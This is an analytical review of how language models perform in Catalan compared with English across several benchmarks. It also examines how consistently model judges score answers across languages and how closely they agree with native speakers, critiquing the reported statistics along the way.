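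*IberBench* (González, Borrego Obrador and colleagues, 2025) was designed to test language models on tasks closer to what companies use them for, such as detecting insults, sorting opinions or recognising fake news. It covers 101 datasets and 23 models with up to 14 billion parameters. For nearly all tasks, the prompts contained no solved examples. Many of the models scored well above chance in Catalan, but only about a third beat chance in Galician, and only three barely did in Basque.

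Models score lower in English than in Catalan on IberBench, but this doesn't reflect their ability in English. The only English task is to recognise machine-written text and identify which model wrote it, and every model did worse at it than random guessing.

González and colleagues also report that the models rank almost identically in every pair of languages, with correlations above 0.99, but this is hard to reconcile with their other results. For 23 models, a Kendall's tau above 0.99 (one of their two measures) allows at most one pair of models to swap places. Yet the three models with the best overall averages all scored below chance in Basque, behind three others that did not. The rankings in at least one pair of languages must therefore differ by more than one swap, so the reported correlations shouldn't count as evidence that a ranking in one language holds in another.

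### Mathematics

On the school mathematics problems in IberoBench, the models had to answer directly, without writing out their reasoning, and they did badly in every language. Llama 3 8B solved 13% of the problems in English and 9% in Catalan, and Mistral 7B solved 13% and 8%. Gemma 7B, however, solved 15% in English, 11% in Spanish and 38% in Catalan. Baucells and colleagues don't explain the 38%. It is probably an error, because the newer and stronger Gemma-2 9B solved only 22% of the Catalan problems in the Barcelona center's tests.

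Even without that result, the scores are too low to be of much use. When a model fails seven out of eight problems in English, its score mostly reflects an inability to do the mathematics.

*LLM performance on mathematical reasoning in Catalan language* (Rhomrasi, 2025) tested stronger models on harder problems. These were secondary-school questions with five options each, taken from Catalan papers of the Kangaroo mathematics competition. DeepSeek's models scored up to 96%, and open models did as well as closed ones. At 96%, the transfer gap can be at most four points, even if the English score is perfect.

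ALIA, the largest of the Barcelona center's models, came last in the same study, even though its developers had given Catalan extra weight in its training. It scored below the 20% or so expected from random guessing, so it must often have given no valid answer or systematically tended to pick wrong ones. Rhomrasi found that it frequently failed to complete its reasoning.

Poor Catalan is unlikely to explain the gap, since the center's models were already weak at school mathematics, which their developers blamed on a lack of specialised training. DeepSeek's models, which weren't built around Catalan, solved nearly all the problems. By early 2025, then, a Catalan speaker with a mathematics problem was much better off using a model that was good at mathematics than one built for Catalan.

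### Questions that a child could answer

Some gaps are much wider on questions that people find trivial. *Multi-LMentry* (Moroni, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell which of two words has more letters, identify the last word of a sentence, or pick out the word in a list that doesn't belong. Native speakers recreated 25 such tasks in nine languages. The questions are easy enough that three beginners in Basque got 96% of a Basque sample right.

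The team tested 18 models with between 360 million and 14 billion parameters. These are percentages of correct answers, not corrected for guessing.

| Model | English | Spanish | Catalan | Basque | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 89.2 | 67.7 | 60.3 | 43.0 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 88.6 | 66.6 | 57.2 | 37.0 | 33.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.3 | 66.9 | 50.0 | 45.1 | 19.3 |
| ANITA 8B | 83.5 | 76.8 | 71.0 | 47.0 | 42.6 |
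| Salamandra 7B | 44.4 | 30.9 | 35.3 | 25.8 | 24.6 |
| Average of all 18 | 59.9 | 47.1 | 37.1 | 23.0 | 20.7 |

On average, the models scored 23 points lower in Catalan than in English, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 38 points lower. These scores are probably a poor measure of the models' command of each language, since the lowest average is for German, which has far more text than Catalan or Basque. Moroni and colleagues suggest that German word forms, compounds and word order make the tasks harder. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't easily explain why a model that can discuss philosophy in German would be unable to find the last word of a German sentence.

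Scoring errors may also explain part of the gap. The models answer in their own words, and a program checks each answer for patterns that indicate it is correct, using about ten patterns per task. When the researchers compared the program's verdicts with human ones, the two matched in 90.8% of cases in English but only 81.4% in Basque. If every mismatch were a correct answer that the program had missed, scoring alone would add about nine points to the Basque gap. Nobody made the same check for Catalan or German.

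ANITA's scores also suggest this. ANITA is a version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama that researchers trained further on Italian. It has the best Catalan score in the study, 21 points above Llama 3.1 8B. Moroni and colleagues attribute this to Italian and Catalan being related, but ANITA also scores 23 points above Llama in German, which isn't a Romance language. Perhaps the extra training taught the model to answer briefly and in a form that the patterns match. If so, a good part of Llama's 38-point gap in Catalan comes from how it presents its answers rather than from its ability in Catalan.

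### Riddles written in Catalan

Vinclat was a daily word game on a Catalan website. *Vinclat* (Pàmies, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,000 of its riddles into a test. Each riddle has four hints, each leading to a word. The player then looks for a solution that connects the words, knowing only how many letters it has.

One riddle has four hints that lead to an eleven-letter solution, "estetoscopi" (stethoscope). The first hint is something that homeopathy, for many people, is not, and the intended word is "medicina" (medicine). The second is the third leg of a stool when you already have money and love, which is "salut" (health). The third is what we perceive with our ears, "so" (sound), and the fourth is to hear attentively, "escoltar" (to listen). DeepSeek-R1 took the first word to be "ciència" (science) but still found the solution, and only the solution counts for the score.

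Other riddles depend on a proverb, a Christmas carol or a Catalan joke. The riddles have no English version, so Vinclat can't measure a transfer gap in the usual sense. But the researchers wrote the instructions in both Catalan and English, and left the hints in Catalan. The table shows the percentage of riddles solved when the prompt stated the number of letters in words.

| Model | Instructions in English | Instructions in Catalan |
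|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.0 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 22.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (no reasoning) | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3 235B, without reasoning | 11.5 | 7.6 |

Pàmies and colleagues call the effect of the instruction language minor, which is true for the models that reason before answering. Without reasoning, the large Qwen3 model solved about a third fewer riddles when its instructions were in Catalan, a larger drop than chance would explain across 1,000 riddles. When the prompt showed the letters as blanks, Catalan instructions lowered its score even more, from 11.0% to 6.3%, but did not lower DeepSeek-V3's. Reasoning may therefore remove a disadvantage that some models have in following Catalan instructions, although the evidence comes from very few models.

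People did much better than the models. Three native speakers with university degrees each attempted 300 riddles, giving up on any that took more than five to seven minutes. They solved 50% without the internet and 71% with it. The models had no internet access, so 50% is the fairer comparison. The best model was about 17 points below that.

It's hard to say how much of that shortfall comes from Catalan. An annotator who reviewed more than 1,800 wrong answers found misread hints, missed references to Catalan books and television, and reasonable alternatives such as "tabú" (taboo) where the expected answer was "secret". Some of Qwen3's answers were words that don't exist in Catalan, such as "meixó", apparently formed from the Spanish "mechón" (a lock of hair). But the models also struggled with the format, which has little to do with the language. DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 33.5% to 23.8% when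 the Catalan prompt showed blanks instead of a letter count.

Vinclat appeared in March 2026, but the models it tested date from early 2025 and none are commercial. Scores rose steeply with model size and with reasoning. The 33.5% is best treated as a historical figure, and current models may well have passed the human scores.

### The claim that AI is 27% worse in Catalan

The most quoted figure about Catalan comes from *Primer va ser el punt. Ara toca posar-hi l'accent* (2026), by Abellà, the director of Accent Obert. It reports that the forty most widely used AI systems work on average 27% worse in Catalan than in English. Accent Obert compared the systems on six kinds of task in English, Spanish, Danish and Catalan. The gap for Danish was half as large, and the systems lost more than 40 points in translation into Catalan.

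Accent Obert is a campaigning organisation, and Abellà was writing to persuade town councils to set their computers to Catalan and to demand good Catalan from their suppliers. That doesn't discredit the figure, but it makes it more important to know the method. Abellà doesn't name the tests, say how many questions they contain or explain how Accent Obert combined the six tasks. It is also unclear whether the 27% is a relative loss or a difference in percentage points.

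The benchmark's design resembles that of a public project that the German development ministry helped to create. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) describes a website that automatically tests popular models in up to 200 languages. The website also has six kinds of task: translation, sorting texts by topic, general knowledge, science, truthfulness and school mathematics. Anyone could select Catalan, Danish, Spanish and English and compute an average gap. But Abellà presents the benchmark as Accent Obert's own work and doesn't mention the Monitor, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

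The question matters because the Monitor has weaknesses that would carry over. In July 2025 it used only ten questions for each combination of model, task and language. A model that gets 70% right in the long run will typically score about 14 points too high or too low on ten questions. Averaging forty models reduces this error, but if all the models answer the same ten questions, it doesn't reduce the part that comes from the choice of questions.

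The Danish comparison would also be doubtful, because a difference between Danish and Catalan could come partly from the translation software. For school mathematics, the Monitor uses a DeepL translation into 20 official EU languages, including Danish but not Catalan. When a test has no existing version in a language, the Monitor uses Google's translation.

Abellà attributes Danish's lead over Catalan to politics. He argues that Danish does better with six million speakers than Catalan does with ten million because Denmark is a state that has invested in digital text and negotiated with technology companies. The amount of text may be the reason, but the number of speakers is a poor measure of it. Saji and colleagues class Danish as a high-resource language. Danish is also closely related to Swedish and Norwegian, and more distantly to English, which may help it as Spanish helps Catalan.

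#### The 40-point loss in translation

The translation result is the most striking part of the claim and the hardest to believe. Automatic translation scores usually count how many words, or pieces of words, a model's translation shares with a human one. Equally good translations can share fewer pieces in one language than in another, because languages differ in word forms, word order and how much freedom a translator has. Pomerenke and colleagues point this out about their own measure, and consider scores for translating *from* a language more comparable because every model then writes in the same set of target languages.

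A 40-point loss from English to Catalan is also too large for the usual scales. Gemma-2 9B's Catalan translations scored 30.8 BLEU in the Barcelona center's tests. A model at that level would have to score above 70 in English to lose 40 points, and machine translation rarely scores that high on general text.

Rescaling could produce such a figure. The Monitor stretches the scores on each task so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 100. If the original scores ran from 10 to 50, a drop of 16 points would become a drop of 40. Whether or not Accent Obert rescaled its scores, the figure doesn't measure how much worse a Catalan translation is. Measuring that would require bilingual readers to rate translations into both languages.

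The translation score also raises the average gap. Suppose the six tasks count equally, the systems average 80 on each in English, and the 27% is a relative loss. The mean gap is then 21.6 points. If the loss on translation is 40 points, the average loss on the other five tasks is about 18 points, or 22%.

#### Forty systems, very different from each other

The spread between systems is more informative than the average. According to Abellà, the best systems, from three or four companies, score between 70% and 75% in Catalan, while Meta's Llama gets 51% and Microsoft's Phi 4 gets 38%, roughly half its English score. He warns that public bodies often choose cheap models like these without knowing how they perform in Catalan. Multi-LMentry gives some independent support for Phi-4 doing worse in Catalan, since the model lost about a third of its English score on that benchmark.

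Abellà writes that someone who asks ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for help in Catalan gets, on average, a service 27% worse than in English. His figure can't show that, because it is an average over forty systems and weak models like Phi 4 make it worse. He gives no English scores for the best systems, so their gap could be much smaller. His advice to town councils to check how a model does in Catalan before buying it is sound even if the 27% is wrong.

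### The gap by kind of task

The table gives gaps in raw percentage points, except where noted. The last column rates how likely the tested models are to have really had a gap of about that size. None of these studies compares English and Catalan scores for a current leading chatbot, and the gaps measured in small models are probably larger than the gaps in those chatbots.

| Kind of task | Gap between English and Catalan | Models tested | Confidence |
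|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a passage | About 3 to 11 points | Small open models, 2023–2024 | Fairly high; several tests and teams agree |
| Everyday reasoning | About 11 to 18 points | Small base models, 2023–2024 | Moderate; models may have seen the English tests |
| School science | About 12 to 15 points | Small base models, 2023–2024 | Moderate, for the same reason |
| School mathematics | 4 to 5 points in two models, reversed in a third | Small base models that were poor at mathematics | Low |
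| Competition mathematics | At most 4 points for the best result | Strong models of early 2025 | Moderate for the best model, unknown for others |
| Elementary questions about words | 23 points on average | Open models up to 14 billion parameters | Low; nobody checked the scoring in Catalan |
| Catalan riddles | No English version; best model 17 points behind people without internet | Strong open models of early 2025 | Fairly high that they trailed people; cause unclear |
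| Translation into Catalan | More than 40 points, on an unknown scale | Forty widely used systems, 2026 | Very low |
| Average of six tasks | 27%, probably a relative loss | Forty widely used systems, 2026 | Low for the size, higher for the spread between systems |

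## Whether model judges give the same score in every language

Most of the Catalan results so far come from tests with an answer key. Writing such as a letter of complaint has no key, so developers often rely on model judges to score it. One reason is that older measures count the words an answer shares with a human version, and so give lower scores to good answers that use different words. In *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings*, Doğruöz and colleagues (2026) found 650 research papers that mention model judges, but only 33 that used them on several languages or on lower-resource ones.

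A judge's score should depend on how good an answer is, whatever language it is in. The usual test is to give the judge the same content in two languages and see whether the scores match. Suppose a judge gives a set of English answers an average of 4.3 out of 5 and gives faithful Catalan translations 4.0. A developer comparing a chatbot's scores in the two languages will then see a 0.3-point gap that comes from the judge. A judge can also score poor Catalan too generously, which hides a real gap in quality.

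### Agreement beyond chance

The most common measure of consistency is *Fleiss' kappa*, a statistic devised to measure how well a group of people agree. Here each language counts as one rater, so the judge's verdicts on the Catalan and Spanish versions of an answer are treated as coming from two different people.

Suppose each answer exists in n languages, and the judge puts every version into a category such as "correct" or "incorrect". If n_ij versions of answer i end up in category j, the share of language pairs that agree on that answer is

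P_i = (Σ n_ij² − n) / (n(n − 1))

The average of P_i over all the answers is the observed agreement, P̄. Some of it would happen by chance. If p_j is the share of all verdicts that fall in category j, the agreement expected by chance is P_e = Σ p_j², and

κ = (P̄ − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Kappa is 1 when every answer gets the same verdict in all languages, and 0 when the verdicts match no more often than they would by chance.

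| Answer | English | Spanish | Catalan | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | correct | correct | 3 of 3 |
| B | correct | correct | correct | 3 of 3 |
| C | correct | correct | incorrect | 1 of 3 |
| D | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | 3 of 3 |

Ten of the 12 pairs agree, so the observed agreement, P̄, is 0.833. Eight of the 12 verdicts are "correct", so the agreement expected by chance, P_e, is (8/12)² + (4/12)², or 0.556. Kappa is therefore 0.625.

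Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the verdicts are the same. Suppose a judge accepts 95 of 100 answers in English and 95 in Catalan, but rejects a different five in each language. Its verdicts match on 90 answers, but 90.5 matches would be expected by chance, so kappa is slightly below zero.

### Five judges and 25 languages

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B, which was built for multilingual use. The models judged answers to questions about passages, solutions to school mathematics problems, translations, summaries and dialogue, in 25 languages that didn't include Catalan. Everything they graded was a gold reference, so an ideal judge would have accepted it all.

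Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3, but the results they list average 0.24 for yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. The problem with one-sided verdicts applies to these low values, because all the answers were correct. The last column below is calculated from the other two by rearranging the kappa formula.

| Judge and task | Gold answers accepted | Kappa | Language pairs that agree |
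|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, questions on passages | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, questions on passages | 92.0% | 0.37 | 91% |
| GPT-4o, school mathematics | 85.0% | 0.24 | 80% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Llama 3.3, translations | 53.6% | 0.15 | 58% |

An average kappa of 0.3 is a poor guide to how often a judge's verdict changes between languages. GPT-3.5 on passages and Llama 3.3 on translations have almost the same kappa, but GPT-3.5's verdicts matched 96% of the time and Llama 3.3's only slightly more than half the time. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.54 on summaries is the highest in the study, yet about a fifth of its pairs of verdicts disagreed.

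*When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026), a follow-up, should have avoided this problem because about half of the answers being judged were wrong. GPT-4.1 judged 94.6% of story endings correctly, with a kappa of 0.29 across languages. These figures are inconsistent. If a judge is wrong 5.4% of the time in each of two languages, its verdicts can differ on at most 10.8% of the answers, and if the verdicts are evenly split between right and wrong, kappa must be at least 0.78. Fu and Lu must have calculated kappa differently or made a mistake.

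Fu and Liu also found less consistency in lower-resource languages. On questions about passages, kappa between English and either Spanish or German ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. On mathematics, it was as low as 0.002 between English and Telugu.

They conclude that neither size nor multilingual training helps. The evidence on size is mixed. Qwen2.5 showed no steady trend between 7 and 72 billion parameters, and the 14-billion version was more consistent than the largest on translations, but the larger Aya model was more consistent than the smaller one. The evidence that multilingual training doesn't help is weak, since Aya's yes/no verdicts were about as consistent as those of Qwen2.5 72B, a model more than twice its size. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of Aya's training from other differences between the two models.

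### Faulty translations as an explanation

A judge may also score two versions of an answer differently because one version is worse. The mathematics problems in Fu and Liu's study come from MGSM, which contains translation errors like the one in the problem about discounted glasses. A good judge should accept the answer key's $40 in English and reject it in German, but doing so would lower its kappa.

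In data from Mehrabi and colleagues, differences between languages accounted for 32.5% of the variation in scores for translations. One of their datasets contained machine translations of varying quality into African languages, and the rest contained human translations. Without the machine translations, the share fell to 3.0%.

In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) had professionals correct a test that a model had translated into Spanish and Basque. The corrections made no systematic difference to how the judges compared with one another. This suggests that uncorrected machine translations may be good enough for choosing between judges, but it doesn't establish whether a judge's scores in Basque and English mean the same thing.

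#### Conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian

Another approach is to have models write new text in each language instead of translating it. Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, had six models write customer-support conversations in three related languages. The industry, the customer's problem and the length came from the same lists each time. GPT-5-mini then graded 100 conversations per model in each language.

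The table shows how closely the rankings of the six models matched between languages. It uses Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs ranked in the same order in both languages minus the share ranked in opposite orders.

| Quality graded | Estonian and Finnish | Estonian and Hungarian | Finnish and Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Grammar | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
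| Fluency | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Coherence | −0.38 | −0.14 | 0.28 |

Chung and Freienthal conclude that a judge can compare models on grammar across these languages without adjustment, but not on coherence (whether the conversation makes sense as a whole).

The grammar result is believable, but the coherence result is doubtful. The average coherence scores in the same paper put the models in nearly the same order in all three languages. Between Estonian and Finnish, only Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini swap places, which would give a tau of 0.87. The paper's main text also gives different coherence figures from its appendix, and the figures above come from the appendix. Chung and Freienthal acknowledge that some models may really have been less coherent in one language, since each model wrote new conversations in each language.

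A stable ranking doesn't make the scores comparable either. Mixtral's average grammar score was 1.63 out of 4 in Estonian, 2.32 in Finnish and 3.97 in English. Mixtral may well write bad Estonian, but the judge may also be harsher on Estonian, and this design can't separate the two effects.

### Higher marks for lower-resource languages

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) found that model judges gave higher scores in languages with less text. Bad translation is a poor explanation for this, because it should normally lower a score. They tested the judges on pairs of good and bad answers in 23 languages, which they describe as professionally translated. Four of the judges were chat models that gave marks from 1 to 5. The other four were reward models, which developers use in post-training and which output a number for the quality of an answer.

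The chat models' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. The reward models tended to give higher scores to languages with a smaller share of the web (a correlation of −0.81). Newer judges were no more consistent across languages, with a gap of 0.55 to 0.63 points for GPT-4.1-mini, depending on the kind of question, and 0.71 to 1.28 for Qwen3 32B with reasoning.

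Pairwise comparison of answers in the same language doesn't reveal this bias, because a judge that adds half a point to every Ukrainian answer still scores the better one higher. The bias appears when a developer sets one pass mark for all languages. On safety questions, one reward model picked the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. With a single pass mark, however, it passed 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

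Zhou and colleagues suspect that model judges are more lenient when they are more uncertain about what good text looks like. They found that scores rose with the models' uncertainty, but language still made a difference after they controlled for it. Translation could still play some part, because half of the answers were the worse of a pair, and a vague translation can make a bad answer's flaws harder to detect. However, it would be an odd coincidence if this happened most in the languages with the least text.

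It's unclear from this pattern how strictly judges would mark Catalan. Its closest relatives in the study are among the languages that judges marked most strictly, but they also have far more text than Catalan.

### Answers made worse on purpose

A judge can also be tested on an answer and a damaged copy of that answer, so that both are in the same language and the right choice is known in advance. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) took ten good answers in each of English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili and used a program to damage them in five ways: cutting sentences, shuffling them, changing numbers, removing names, and padding the answer with repetition. The quality of the original matters much less in this test, because even a clumsily written answer is better than the same answer with its ending cut off.

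The judge was a compressed version of Qwen2.5 7B, small enough to run on a laptop, and it saw each pair in both orders.

| Language | Chose the better answer | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% |

KC combines these figures into a reliability score, with deductions for favouring one position or longer answers. The score is 0.71 for Hindi and 0.55 for Swahili, a difference of 16 points, though the paper reports 23.

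With only ten answers per language, one or two unusual ones could shift these results a lot. The damage may also have been uneven, because the program finds names partly by their capital letters, which Hindi and Arabic don't have. Still, the judge changed its verdict on half of the Swahili pairs when the order changed, which a bad translation can't explain, so it is of little use in Swahili. The method would be easy to repeat in Catalan with a better judge and more answers.

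### The same text with different instructions

Mehrabi and colleagues kept the text fixed and changed the judge and its instructions instead. They tested nine ways of prompting:

- plain instructions with a marking scheme
- the same with two graded examples
- separate marks for each criterion before the overall one
- step-by-step reasoning before the mark
- the role of an expert, such as a professional translator
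- three attempts, with the most common mark counting
- English instructions with a note about the language of the text
- instructions in the language of the text
- translation of the text into English before marking

The four judges were Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. They marked translations, summaries, answers to questions and mathematics solutions from 13 datasets, though not every prompting method suited every task. They produced 1,068,528 valid scores.

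Variance measures how much the scores differ from their average. The researchers divided it among the factors to see which mattered most. Each factor's share, η², is the variation associated with it divided by the total variation. The share was 0.087 for the choice of judge, 0.012 for the way of prompting, and 0.056 for the interaction between the two.

An interaction means that the effect of a prompt depends on the judge. Suppose prompt A gets a 4 from one judge and a 2 from another, and prompt B gets a 2 from the first and a 4 from the second. Both prompts average 3 and so do both judges, so all of the variance comes from the interaction. The interaction here was more than four times as large as the effect of prompting alone, so recommending a particular prompt is of little use without specifying the judge.

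The three shares add up to only 15.5%, so most of the variation came from other sources, such as the texts. The shares also differed widely between tasks. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in marks for summaries but under 1% for translations.

#### Instructions in Catalan

Prompting in the language of the text had opposite effects on different judges. The table shows how much each judge's average mark changed when the instructions switched from plain English to that language.

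| Judge | Catalan | Spanish | French | Average of 19 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +1.82 | +1.84 | +1.24 | +0.83 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | −0.06 | +0.22 | +0.20 | −0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.35 | −0.91 | −0.68 | −0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.35 | −0.58 | −0.74 | −0.10 |

Each judge scored the same text both times, so translation quality can't explain these changes. Most of the texts were gold references, so a drop in score usually means a worse judgement. Aya's scores fell by 2.16 points in Yoruba and 1.20 in Swahili but hardly changed in Catalan.

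Gemma's rise of 1.82 is probably not a strong argument for writing instructions in Catalan, because almost any change of prompt seems to have corrected its low scores. With plain English instructions, Gemma gave much lower scores than the other judges, averaging only 2.29 on answers to questions. Its scores came into line with theirs when the instructions were in Catalan, but also under the other prompting methods, including those in English.

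The Catalan instructions were also not an exact translation. In the example that Mehrabi and colleagues publish, the English instructions describe the judge as an evaluator and require a mark on each criterion before the overall one, while the Catalan instructions describe it as an expert and require only a single mark. Native speakers had checked the Catalan, though not every other language, but some of the effect may still come from these differences in content.

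A study from the Basque Country also found that English instructions worked better. Zubiaga and colleagues trained small judge models to mark Spanish and Basque answers. The judges' scores correlated better with the reference scores when the marking scheme was in English during both training and testing. When tested with English schemes, judges trained on English schemes reached a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.56 for those trained on translated schemes.

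The language of the instructions may matter less with stronger judges. When Chung and Freienthal gave GPT-5-mini instructions in Estonian instead of English, no model's average score changed by more than 0.11 points on any of the four qualities. For Catalan, English instructions are the safer default with an open model like Qwen2.5. A developer can check any other judge by having it score a few dozen texts with instructions in each language.

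#### Which prompts the judges agree on

Mehrabi and colleagues also ranked the prompting methods by average score and compared the rankings across judges. For translations, the average rank correlation was 0.46 in high-resource languages and 0.04 in low-resource ones. They interpret this as judges agreeing much less in languages with less text.

The correlation doesn't decline steadily, however. It was 0.02 for the mid-resource group that includes Catalan, but 0.39 for Hausa and Swahili. Only seven prompting methods applied to translations, and most scores were close to 5, so small differences could change their ranking. For summaries and answers to questions, the judges didn't agree even in high-resource languages. The 0.02 is therefore hard to attribute to a shortage of Catalan text, but it does mean that a prompt that suits one judge in Catalan may not suit another.

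Step-by-step reasoning seemed to give the most even marks across languages. The researchers divided the standard deviation of the languages' average marks by their mean, and got 0.036 for step-by-step reasoning and 0.135 for plain instructions. But they didn't use step-by-step reasoning for translations, where marks varied most between languages. On summaries alone, the gap was much smaller, with 0.021 for step-by-step reasoning and 0.031 for plain instructions. Instructions in the language of the text gave the most uneven marks on summaries, at 0.099.

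#### How far the Catalan results go

The Catalan part of the study covers up to 200 each of translations, summaries and answers to questions. It includes no mathematics, and the languages that were tested on mathematics had only eight problems each. The Catalan summaries and questions come from Catalan datasets with no matching English versions, so the results show how a judge's scores for Catalan depend on its instructions, but not whether Catalan gets the same scores as English.

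Using gold references also left little room for differences to show, because average marks for answers to questions and for human translations were above 4.5. When the researchers gave some of the judges real model output in African languages, the marks were lower and more spread out. Aya's average fell from 4.35 to 3.68, and its standard deviation rose from 0.68 to 1.41. A chatbot's Catalan answers will also vary in quality, so the effects of prompting on them could be larger or smaller than those in the table.

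### Two judges on the same Valencian sentences

The choice of judge can also change how large a transfer gap appears. *Do LLMs exhibit the same commonsense capabilities across languages?* (Martínez-Murillo, Lloret and colleagues, 2025) tested small open models in English, Spanish, Dutch and Valencian, the variety of Catalan spoken in the Valencian Community. Each prompt gave the model three words and asked for a plausible sentence that used all of them. Some prompts also included a few sentences of context.

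Two models built for judging, Prometheus 2 and JudgeLM, scored the sentences for common sense. Both generally scored English highest, but JudgeLM rated Valencian about as highly as English when the prompt included context. Their scores also differed on whether context helped. JudgeLM gave one Qwen model clearly higher scores in Valencian when it had context, but Prometheus 2 did not.

Martínez-Murillo and colleagues still call the two judges largely consistent, which is fair in that both rank English first. The disagreement matters more for measuring how far behind Valencian is, because someone using JudgeLM alone could conclude that a little context closes the gap. Both judges scored the same sentences, so neither translation nor writing quality can explain the difference. Their instructions might explain it, since Prometheus 2 followed a description of each score from 1 to 5, while JudgeLM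 gave a score from 0 to 10, which the researchers rescaled.

Many studies would miss a disagreement like this because they use judges from only one family of models, as did 15 of the 33 papers that Doğruöz and colleagues examined.

None of these studies reports how a judge marks the same answers in English and Catalan. Such a test could use XQuAD-ca and its English original. Giving the judge a right and a wrong answer to each question would keep the verdicts balanced, and a bilingual reader could check any item where the judge's verdict differed between the two languages.

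## Whether model judges agree with native speakers

A model judge can be consistent across languages and still be wrong, so researchers have to compare its verdicts with those of people who read the language well. A judge that accepted every answer would be consistent but useless, and Fu and Liu's consistency test couldn't have exposed it because every answer in the test was correct. A judge can also make the same mistake across languages, for example by scoring longer answers higher in both English and Catalan.

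Native speakers disagree with each other, which limits how often a model judge can agree with them. Suppose two Catalan speakers each assess 90% of answers correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the only verdicts are "right" and "wrong", they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the answers. A flawless judge would agree with either of them only 90% of the time, and a judge that agrees 82% of the time is about as good as another speaker. A judge's rate of agreement with people is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other.

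How well model judges agree with people depends on the task as well as the language. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) compared models' verdicts with people's on 20 datasets and found that models were reliable at some tasks, such as checking whether an answer follows instructions, but much less so at others. Asking them to reason step by step didn't consistently help.

### True and false answers in Catalan

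The best evidence on Catalan comes from *Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025), for which professionals translated TruthfulQA, a set of 817 English questions that invite common misconceptions, into Catalan, Basque, Galician and Spanish. In one question, about why chameleons change colour, the popular answer of camouflage counts as false and temperature regulation counts as true.

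The researchers tested 12 open models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families, half before post-training and half after. For each language, people marked 100 answers from each of four models as truthful or not. The researchers then trained several model judges to do the same and used *Cohen's kappa* to measure how well they agreed with people. Like Fleiss' kappa, it removes the agreement expected by chance, but it compares only two raters.

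| Judge and the language of its training examples | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, English only | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B, English only | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 2 9B, all five languages | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The best judge agreed with people as well in Catalan as in English. Its kappa in Catalan was 0.75, which means its verdicts matched people's on about 88% of answers, assuming it called answers truthful about as often as they did. Under the same assumption, its verdicts matched on about 80% of answers in Basque. Adding machine-translated training examples raised the Catalan kappa from 0.60 to 0.75, so a developer can improve a judge a lot without paying anyone to mark Catalan answers for training.

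Calvo Figueras and colleagues report that people agreed with one another about as much as they agreed with the judge. That comparison used only 50 answers per language, so each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.2. The researchers also used the same human marks to choose the best judge and to measure its agreement with people, which makes the reported agreement slightly too high. It's plausible that this judge is as good as a person at spotting falsehoods in Catalan, but the study doesn't firmly establish this.

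#### The gap according to people and to the judge

The study also shows whether a judge distorts the transfer gap. These are the percentages of answers that people and the best judge marked as truthful. People marked answers to 100 questions, and the judge marked answers to all 817.

| Model | People, English | People, Catalan | People, Basque | Judge, English | Judge, Catalan | Judge, Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
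| Gemma 2 27B | 73 | 71 | 62 | 84.0 | 78.0 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67 | 62 | 48 | 75.9 | 69.2 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 67 | 63 | 34 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, before post-training | 36 | 58 | 54 | 44.2 | 58.8 | 48.2 |

For the three models with post-training, the average gap between English and Catalan is 3.7 points according to people and 4.5 according to the judge. The gap between English and Basque is 21 points according to people and 18 according to the judge. The judge's percentages are about six points higher than people's in both English and Catalan, perhaps partly because the questions differ, but this difference cancels out in the gap between the two languages. With only 100 questions, the human figures could easily be off by several points. Even so, using the judge doesn't seem to widen or narrow the Catalan gap much.

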